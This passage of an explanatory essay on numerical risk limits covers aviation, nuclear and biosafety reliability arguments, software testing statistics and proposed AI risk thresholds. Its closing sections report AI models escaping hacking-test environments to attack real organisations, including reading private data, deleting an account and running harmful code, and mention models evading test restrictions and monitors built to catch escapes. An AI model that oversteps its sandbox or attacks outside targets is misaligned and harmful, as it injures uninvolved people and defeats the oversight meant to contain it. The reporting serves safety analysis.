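The goals also don't cover land contamination. In 1997 the NRC staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown that contamination is a major harm, and after Fukushima they gave the commissioners the option of a policy on property damage. The commissioners chose to update their guidance on costs and benefits instead. An accident like Fukushima, where the evacuation did residents more known harm than the radiation, might barely count toward a limit that includes only radiation deaths.

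### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators started from the accident record. Past airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and roughly one in ten of these came from a failure in the aircraft's systems. That gave one system-related accident in 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

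1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* reaches the same figure from a draft of the regulators' guidance, which required each system to have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours. The starting point was one fatal accident per million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that a person who lives for 100 years lives for about 876,000 hours, so at that rate an hour of flying is about as risky as an average hour of a very long life.

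One in a billion is thus the limit for each kind of failure, and the allowance for a whole airliner is much higher. The figure of 100 kinds of failure was a round assumption. If there were 1,000, each at its limit, system failures alone would cause one accident per million hours. Airliners seem to do better than the allowance. If the 38.7 million flights of 2025 lasted two hours on average, the allowance of one system-related accident per 10 million hours would have meant about eight that year. From 2021 to 2025, airlines had only about six fatal accidents a year from all causes.

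Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), aircraft designers must assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft must still be able to land safely. A manufacturer therefore can't justify relying on one part by calculating that it almost never fails. The rule only helps if designers recognise how serious a failure would be. Boeing did not recognise this for the 737 MAX software that relied on one sensor.

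### How the risk adds up across facilities

A limit for one facility can look very strict while the total risk is not. Suppose each of 100 facilities has a one in a million chance of a release each year, and all of them run for 50 years. That makes 5,000 facility-years, and the chance of at least one release is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

| Limit per facility-year | Chance of at least one release |
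|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05% |

A regulator can also work backwards from the total risk society will accept. If that is a 1 in 10,000 chance of any release over the 50 years, each facility's limit must be 1 in 50 million a year. If the number of facilities doubles, the limit for each must halve. A regulator who approves facilities one at a time can let the total risk keep growing even though each facility meets its own limit.

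The same thing happens when a limit applies to each type of accident. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. The authorities replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same but stated it explicitly. Koessler and colleagues conclude that the fewer kinds of accident a limit covers, the stricter it should be.

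This calculation assumes that the facilities fail independently. At the other extreme, if all 100 always failed together because of a shared fault, the chance of any release over 50 years would be only 1 in 20,000, but any failure would cause 100 releases at once. That could be a much worse disaster if the facilities held a poisonous gas, but if they held a virus that spreads everywhere from a single leak, the other 99 leaks might make little difference.

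### When a release could kill nearly everyone

A 0.5% chance of a release may be tolerable if the release would kill a dozen people, but not if it would kill millions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts a bridge collapse, where the harm is limited and doesn't spread, with a laboratory storing an engineered virus that has a significant chance of killing almost everyone on Earth if it escapes. The laboratory would need far higher safety standards than bridges or aircraft, and higher than people now apply to almost anything. It should even withstand a nuclear attack, since such attacks are too likely to ignore. Carlsmith gives the need for such high standards as one key reason never to create the virus.

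A limit on individual risk would not account for how many people could die at once. If the store had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's annual risk would be one in a million, at the edge of what British nuclear regulators call "broadly acceptable". But with 8 billion people in the world, the expected toll from that one building would be 8,000 deaths a year.

If the table of deaths and frequencies allows an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a million years, extending it to 8 billion deaths would allow such an accident only once in 8 trillion years, to keep the expected number of deaths per year the same. If the limit fell as steeply as Farmer's line, it would be almost 3,000 times lower still. Counting the future generations that would never be born is a reason to lower it further.

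A very low limit also forces the builders to plan for rarer events. If the limit is one release in a billion years, they have to consider anything that could break the building open and happens more often than that. Suppose a war has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the site each year. The building would have to survive 99,999 out of 100,000 such attacks just to keep releases from war within the limit, and that would leave no room for releases caused by fires, floods or staff errors.

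A rule this strict, which forbids any conceivable route to catastrophe, could stop research on dangerous viruses that would have prevented a natural epidemic. That is a good reason to count the benefits of such research, but it is a weak defence of Carlsmith's store. The people who want the virus would still have to show that it offers a benefit worth a risk to everyone, and that they could not get that benefit in a safer way.

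Physicists may once have set a numerical limit on risk for a decision of this kind. In 1942 some of those working on the American atomic bomb considered whether its heat could start a nuclear reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl S. Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had led part of the project. She reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The calculations had come out slightly lower, she wrote, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

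The story is doubtful. The figure appears in Buck's paraphrase, 14 years after the test, and no calculation from the time is known to contain it. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical work, later denied that there was any such probability. A 1946 technical report compares the energy that burning air would produce with the energy it would lose and finds that the reaction could not sustain itself, which gives a safety margin rather than a probability. Some later accounts change the limit from three in a million to one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

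Even if Compton did set the limit, it was far looser than the methods above would give. A three in a million chance of killing the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive comes to about 7,000 expected deaths from a single test. The acceptable risk depends heavily on the alternative, which in this case was a world war that was killing millions.

### Proposed limits for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to follow Compton's example and calculate the probability that a highly advanced AI system would escape human control before they build one. He named this probability the "Compton constant", and his own estimate of it was above 90%. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a limit on the risk of human extinction on the order of one in 100 million a year. That would still mean 80 expected deaths a year, so Russell's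 limit is strict by industry standards but looser than one that holds expected deaths constant.

Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about using such numbers directly. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a capability threshold, which is an AI model's ability to do something that triggers extra precautions. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. It would then identify the ways a model could help an attacker and estimate which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, and staff test new models for them.

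This indirect route is more practical because a company can test whether a model gives useful instructions much more easily than it can estimate how many people will die as a result. But if nobody sets a risk threshold first, the capability thresholds may allow far more danger in one area than in another. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable.

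It may instead tempt the company to lower the estimate, much as NASA's managers arrived at 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one can easily skew the total. They still think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, because there are few past incidents to learn from and people don't understand well why AI systems fail.

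A limit on added risk also requires someone to choose a baseline. If a company measures added risk against what its competitors will soon release anyway, almost any model looks harmless. Every company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be "intolerable". They could define it by a model's capabilities instead of by a probability, and most of the published numbers and tests describe what a model can do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to a scale of security levels for protecting their models against theft, but these levels are not failure rates either.

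OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about severity than about likelihood. Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the passages on accepting risk don't define that phrase with a probability. For loss of control, the framework describes three tiers of ability, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. In the highest tier, people monitoring a model cannot reliably tell whether it is evading their control. As a useful precaution, OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out.

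The missing number matters when a company has to decide whether its precautions are good enough. In July 2026 OpenAI explained why it had restored limited internal access to a model that had got around its test environment's restrictions. New monitoring caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and staff judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. That is evidence of improvement, but without a limit set beforehand, outsiders can't tell how many missed actions would have been too many.

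### Consent and permission

Most numerical limits multiply deaths by probability without accounting for who might die. Two plants can have the same expected number of deaths even if one endangers well-paid workers who chose the job and the other endangers children who live next to the plant. People do care about this difference, though Starr's factor of 1,000 may be unreliable. When researchers recently repeated a 1970s survey of Americans, dread still explained much of how people ranked risks, and whether a risk was voluntary and controllable mattered more than before.

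Regulators can answer part of the objection by adding other limits. A cap on individual risk protects the person who lives nearest to a plant, even when the total risk is small. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Regulators can also consult the public before choosing a number, as the NRC did.

These remedies suit hazards that can harm people only within a limited area. If an accident could kill people everywhere, most of those at risk have no vote in the country that permits the work and receive little of the profit. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more right than companies to decide what risk society should accept. That is surely correct, but a national regulator can't consent to a risk on behalf of other countries, and no international body has set a limit on the risk from AI.

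Another objection is that companies can treat an official limit as permission. If the limit is one in a million, a company that calculates a risk of one in two million may claim the right to go ahead, even with a hazard that nobody needs. Engineers who follow the inherent safety approach first ask whether the hazard has to exist. Radiation protection combines the two approaches. Its international principles first require a new use of radiation to do more good than harm, and then limit the doses.

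A company that builds a hazard accepts some level of risk even if it refuses to name a number. Defra tacitly accepted the risk from the leaking drain at Pirbright. A stated limit at least lets outsiders object that it is too high.

A strict limit can work as a permit or a ban, depending largely on who has the burden of proof. The builders of Carlsmith's store will never be allowed to open it if they must first show that it will leak less than once in 8 trillion years. But the store will probably open if its opponents must show that it will leak more often than that, because they are unlikely to manage it either.

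## Whether a very low failure rate can be shown in advance

Whoever has the burden of proof needs evidence, and the simplest kind is a long run of trials without a failure. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and no trial affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers often ask for 95% confidence, which means ruling out every p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies:

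(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show that a valve fails less than once in 1,000 demands, staff must therefore test it about 3,000 times without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 4,700 tests in all, with no further failures. The shuttle had launched 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight, so NASA could have used the rule to claim only that the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight was below about 1 in 8.

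Aviation regulators allow each kind of catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running at once would need 342 years. The test conditions would also have to match real use throughout, and the design would have to stay the same, because a changed design would have no test record yet.

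### Why software testing falls short

Engineers can often avoid such long tests of metal parts by overloading the parts instead. A beam that holds three times its intended load will very probably hold the intended one. Overloading software doesn't give the same assurance, because software that withstands heavy use can still fail on one unusual combination of inputs.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Someone testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

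One way to predict a program's failure rate is to measure how quickly it falls as programmers find and fix faults, and then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 faults. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

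One exception is a system that receives only one input a day in use but can be tested with ten a second. Even if it failed only at the required rate, testers would expect to see a failure within about 16 months. Few critical systems can be tested this way, because flight controls need ten or more inputs a second, slower systems usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check that every answer is correct.

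Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults causing the most failures tend to be found first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and each repair improves the program less than the one before. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which might take just as long to find.

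They also calculated what an observer with no other knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of another t hours without a failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A company's record gives only limited assurance. If its last ten programs all met a strict target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, and only if the new project resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a program may be as reliable as its designers hope, but argue that nobody could know this until people had used it for a very long time.

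### Starting with some confidence

An engineer who has studied a design carefully knows more about it than the test results show. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account by having the engineer assign probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test and update them afterwards. But a full set of probabilities requires more detail than anyone can justify, and when a test produces no failures, the invented detail can determine the conclusion.

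Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a system meets its design goal. Mathematicians then find the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe, and was aiming for a car 100 times safer. The pessimistic assumption is that if the car misses the goal, its failure rate is just above the human rate, where testing is least likely to expose it. The number of miles without a fatal accident is then roughly:

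n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / p

Here p is the human rate, θ is the confidence before testing that the car meets the goal, and 19 comes from 95% confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1.

| Starting point | Miles without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 10% confident | 476 million |
| Rule of three | 275 million |
| 90% confident | 69 million |
| 95% confident | None |

The last row shows the method's limit. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test, so the conclusion depends entirely on whatever justified that confidence. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence would still need about 750 million hours of testing, or 85,000 years, to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The method also becomes much stricter after failures. If cars had killed 43 people, a company that started with 90% confidence would need 79 billion miles to show that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers,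 compared with 5 billion by the classical method.

Changing the software makes the calculation harder. Suppose the company has driven the old version 69 million miles without a death. If it is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more miles. If it is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, far more than if it had tested the new version from the beginning. The requirement is so high because a pessimist would explain the old version's record by assuming that the old version was unusually good and the new one isn't.

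Adding more evidence from an old setting eventually stops raising confidence about a new one. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 test scenarios in a new setting without failure. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, but adding more has little further effect.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point to earlier work in which small departures from this assumption made a significant difference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes some cases where a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence should become less confident as successful runs accumulate, because tests that resemble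 each other may all be missing the same fault.

### Early operation and simple designs

Airliners carry complex software that nobody has tested for 342,000 years, and their safety record is excellent. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation. They suggest that careful checking mainly raises the chance, q, that a program has no dangerous faults at all. If a faulty program fails on each flight with probability f, then:

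chance of n flights without a failure = q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If q is 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never causes a catastrophe, whether the aircraft make a thousand flights or 100 million.

Regulators also want protection in case the software does have a fault, and operating experience can provide some. When q is above 90%, Rushby and colleagues find that a failure-free record about a tenth as long as the total period being assessed gives useful extra confidence. A thousand failure-free test flights can therefore support a small fleet's first 10,000 flights, which can then support 100,000, and so on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that applies this step-by-step approach to self-driving vehicles.

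The weak point of this approach is the estimate of q. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 100 approved programs contain a dangerous fault would take a record of about 300 earlier programs, none of which ever revealed one. Rushby and colleagues proposed collecting such records and asking certifiers for their estimates. A program can also match its specification perfectly when the specification is wrong, as happened with the *Mars Polar Lander*. The approach also relies on the first passengers to help test the program. Society may accept that for an aircraft, but not for a store whose first leak could kill everyone.

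A simpler design can reduce the testing needed. A hypothetical safety device with 20 on-off inputs and no memory of earlier inputs has about a million possible input combinations. At ten a second, a tester can check them all in 29 hours. With 40 inputs, the same test would take about 3,500 years. Engineers can therefore put the critical function in a small, separate device and let the complicated software do everything else.

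British nuclear guidance took a similar approach, according to Littlewood and Strigini. It told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Thirty thousand successful tests can support that figure, and other safety equipment has to provide the rest of the protection. But the assessors then have to show that this equipment doesn't share the software's weaknesses.

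A mathematical proof can cover more cases than testing, but it applies only to a formal description of the device and its surroundings. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no problem for which it had done so yet. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reported that the tools had improved but complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

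Computers had also become fast enough to simulate far more tests. The doubt was now whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that judged the answers was right. The targets had also become stricter. The protection system for the Sizewell B reactor in England had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the one for a newer British design no more than once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini said they had not set a universal limit on what engineers can show, since a few lines of code in a shutdown system are much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

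### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every method so far depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows how an expert's doubt limits what the expert can claim. Suppose an expert is 99.9% sure that a system fails less than once in a million demands. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. The expert can then claim only that it fails no more than about once in 1,000 demands, a rate a thousand times higher.

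Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a related point about catastrophes, without assuming the worst. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is sound, s the risk if it is flawed, and d the chance that it is flawed. Then:

overall risk = r(1 − d) + sd

A scientific report gives only r. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk. The calculation is:

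(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The argument therefore can't support a risk estimate much below one in a million. Making the report's own estimate a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. The same limit applies to any safety case, including one for an AI system.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in leading journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout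 reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars we see. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

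It did contain a mistake. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can thus have a true conclusion, which is why s, the risk that remains if the argument is flawed, matters so much. It is also the hardest number to estimate:

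| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

The table holds the report's estimate at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000, but the overall risk still varies by a factor of 50,000 because it depends on another number that is close to a guess. Critics can fairly say that the formula replaces false precision with a guess, but relying on the report's figure alone is also a guess, because it means treating the second half of the formula as zero.

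The reasoning is most useful when a claimed probability is extremely small, because nobody can be anywhere near that sure of having made no mistake. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own argument. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the best estimate is still about one in 10 million.

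Ord and colleagues mainly recommend using several independent arguments. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made similar charged black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth has survived. Third, if they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Using several arguments is a form of defence in depth and has the same weakness, because one mistaken assumption can defeat several arguments at once. Ord and colleagues therefore also recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

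### Predicted and actual core melts

They also suggest checking whether a method correctly predicts more common accidents. Nuclear power has the best record for such a check. Rasmussen's team estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, which a 2003 study for the European Commission described as a common result. The world's power reactors had run for about 14,400 reactor-years by 2011 and have now run for roughly 21,000, so at the predicted rate there should have been about one melt.

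The actual number depends on which accidents are counted. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, counted 11 power reactors with serious core damage up to 2011. Five of them had damage light enough for their owners to repair and restart them. A narrower count includes only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi.

| What counts | Number | One in about | Chance of at least this many if the prediction is right |
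|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors with serious core damage | 11 | 1,900 reactor-years | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Reactors in the three largest accidents | 5 | 4,200 reactor-years | 0.5% |
| The same accidents, counted once each | 3 | 7,000 reactor-years | 9% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 10,500 reactor-years | 28% |

The last column treats the events as independent, which is clearly wrong for the three Fukushima reactors that one wave disabled, so there is good reason to count Fukushima once when testing the prediction. But the prediction is a rate per reactor, and an analyst who wants to know how many reactors will melt down has to count all three. A method based on reactors failing one at a time will get that number wrong.

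Leaving out Chernobyl is harder to justify. Its design differed greatly from the American reactors that Rasmussen's team studied, so its accident is weak evidence about their calculations. But after any accident, someone can find a reason why that plant was unusual, and a record that excludes every unusual plant will always look good. The broadest count is too inclusive, because it covers early experimental designs that nobody would build now. On all of these counts, melts have occurred more often than once in 20,000 reactor-years, but only the broader counts provide strong evidence against the prediction.

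Owners have made many reactors safer since Fukushima, and no power reactor is known to have had a core melt in the roughly 6,600 reactor-years since then. By the rule of three, that shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 2,200 reactor-years. To show that reactors now meet the American target of 1 in 10,000, the world's fleet would have to run without a melt for about 70 years from 2011.

### Two assessments of a laboratory in Kansas

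A new laboratory has no record to compare with its predicted failure rate. The US Department of Homeland Security planned to study foot-and-mouth disease and other animal diseases at the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country. Congress withheld construction money until the department had assessed the risk and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

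The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* reported "several major shortcomings" in the department's 2010 work. From the department's figures, the reviewers calculated a nearly 70% chance of a release causing an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, and they thought its methods might have underestimated the risk. The department strengthened the design, partly against tornadoes, and in 2012 a second assessment by its contractors put the chance at about 0.11%.

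If the risk is spread evenly over the 50 years, the first figure is equivalent to one such release in about 42 years, and the second to one in about 45,000 years. The estimated rate fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, before the building existed.

The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the new assessment a "substantial improvement" but still considered it technically inadequate in critical respects. According to the review, the assessment assumed too few human errors without good evidence, underestimated how much virus could escape, and mishandled the ways one failure can make another more likely. As with the hypothetical reactor's pumps, treating linked failures as independent can make the estimated risk many times too low.

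The 2012 assessment attributed most of the remaining risk to tornadoes and earthquakes. These hazards deserve attention in Kansas, because a tornado could break open the building and cut its power at the same time, but they are probably not the main danger. At Pirbright the virus probably escaped through a neglected drain, and other laboratories have released pathogens that staff wrongly believed were dead. The designers in Kansas may have nearly eliminated such ordinary mistakes, but the reviewers' comments on human error suggest that the analysts underestimated them.

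The assessments also excluded terrorism and other malicious acts, so even a perfect calculation would have covered only accidents. Experience will not soon show whether the first estimate was right, because even if it was, the laboratory has about a 79% chance of getting through its first ten years without such a release.

### The risk of a pandemic from influenza research

An even larger disagreement concerns experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. In 2011 a team led by Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that it had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Fouchier wanted to learn which changes might allow a virus in nature to start a pandemic, but others feared that the altered virus could escape and start one.

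In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, used past laboratory infections to estimate the risk of a widespread outbreak. American laboratories at the second-highest containment level had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents, or 0.2% a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak, which makes the chance of such an outbreak roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Because a pandemic could kill so many people, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year of such work in one laboratory.

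Fouchier replied that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. His estimate is 3 million to 30 million times lower than theirs.

Most of the gap comes from the precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories. Fouchier started from the features of his own laboratory, where staff handled the virus in sealed cabinets, wore respirators and were vaccinated against bird flu. After an accident, they could be given antiviral drugs and quarantined. If six precautions each stop nine infections in ten and work independently, together they reduce the risk a millionfold.

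But these precautions don't all work independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't take the drugs or go into quarantine, so one oversight defeats both. The student in Singapore who caught SARS did not know that the virus was in the samples. The same precaution can also be counted twice. The laboratories in the American record already used safety cabinets and filtered air, so their infection rate already includes the effect of that equipment.

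Fouchier's argument about the type of germ is stronger. None of the 11 infections in the American reports from 2004 to 2010 involved a virus, so the rate for influenza may be much lower than 0.2%. But the record is too short to show that it is. By the rule of three, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years would still be consistent with a rate as high as about 0.15%, and the limit is higher because not all of those years involved viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are probably too high for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's, but nothing in the record supports an estimate millions of times lower.

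Under Ord and colleagues' formula, Fouchier's number would have little support even if his argument were very good. Suppose his argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 1 in 10,000 a year is correct. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

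## Setup errors that connected AI test environments to the internet

Fouchier's estimate depended on every precaution in his laboratory working as he described it. Several AI companies similarly relied on the test environments of Irregular, an Israeli firm that measures how well new models can hack. The companies thought these environments had no internet connection, but a setup error had left some of them connected. In 2026, models used that connection to break into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

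### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains, the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag.

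For one exercise, Irregular's engineers invented a company name. They normally check that no real company has the name, but this time they missed a little-known website, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated company, and in the vast majority of runs models kept to those addresses. But in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked that instead. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, this happened after about 1,800 actions.

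Anthropic eventually found four incidents, each in a different exercise:

| Claude model | Runs | Why it looked elsewhere | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Changed one organisation's settings and read a person's private information |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had the target's name | Read several hundred rows of one company's data and deleted a user account |
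| Mythos 5 | 1 | It tried to reach its target through a public software registry | Ran harmful code on 15 systems and entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | It could not reach its target | Broke into one company's application |

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had overcome a working boundary and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day. The earliest incident dates from January, so the opening had existed for about six months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected anything, but the software registry's automatic security system removed the harmful code within about an hour.

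### One false belief and several missing barriers

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in London in November that "the isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". He blamed human error and time pressure, Bloomberg reported.

The time pressure is plausible, since Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a new model and at least one other for comparison. Some exercises also need internet access because real attackers use it, so someone has to set the isolation correctly for each job. Lahav said the repair was straightforward and took less than a day, but he has released few technical details, so outsiders can't tell which setting was wrong or who should have checked it.

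Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet carefully, monitoring the logs live, or reading the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards would have helped to reveal the fault sooner. The belief that the environment was sealed weakened all three barriers, so they were less independent than they looked. A simulation full of fictional companies seemed to need little watching. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards used on its public models to measure what the models could do without them, which was safe only if the environment contained the models.

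The model's instructions repeated the false belief that the test environment had "no internet access". A model given such instructions has reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise, much as the laboratories that received live anthrax from the CDC had no reason to doubt that it was dead.

Leaving the safeguards on would not have been a simple remedy, because they would have prevented the tests from running. Anthropic later tried the filters that stop its customers from hacking, and they would have blocked all three of the incidents it examined in depth. But the filters reacted to the opening instructions, since any capture-the-flag exercise involves an attack. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and it reports that they catch these incidents reliably. It built them after the incidents, however, so catching the next escape will be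 harder than catching these.

In January, a fault in Anthropic's software also played a part. The early version of Opus 4.6 had given its target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the exercise impossible. It recognised this and tried to abort, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings and found the same way out that the research model later used. The run ended only when the model had used up its computing allowance, whereas a fail-safe test would have ended at the first attempt to abort.

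### Four developers and one supplier

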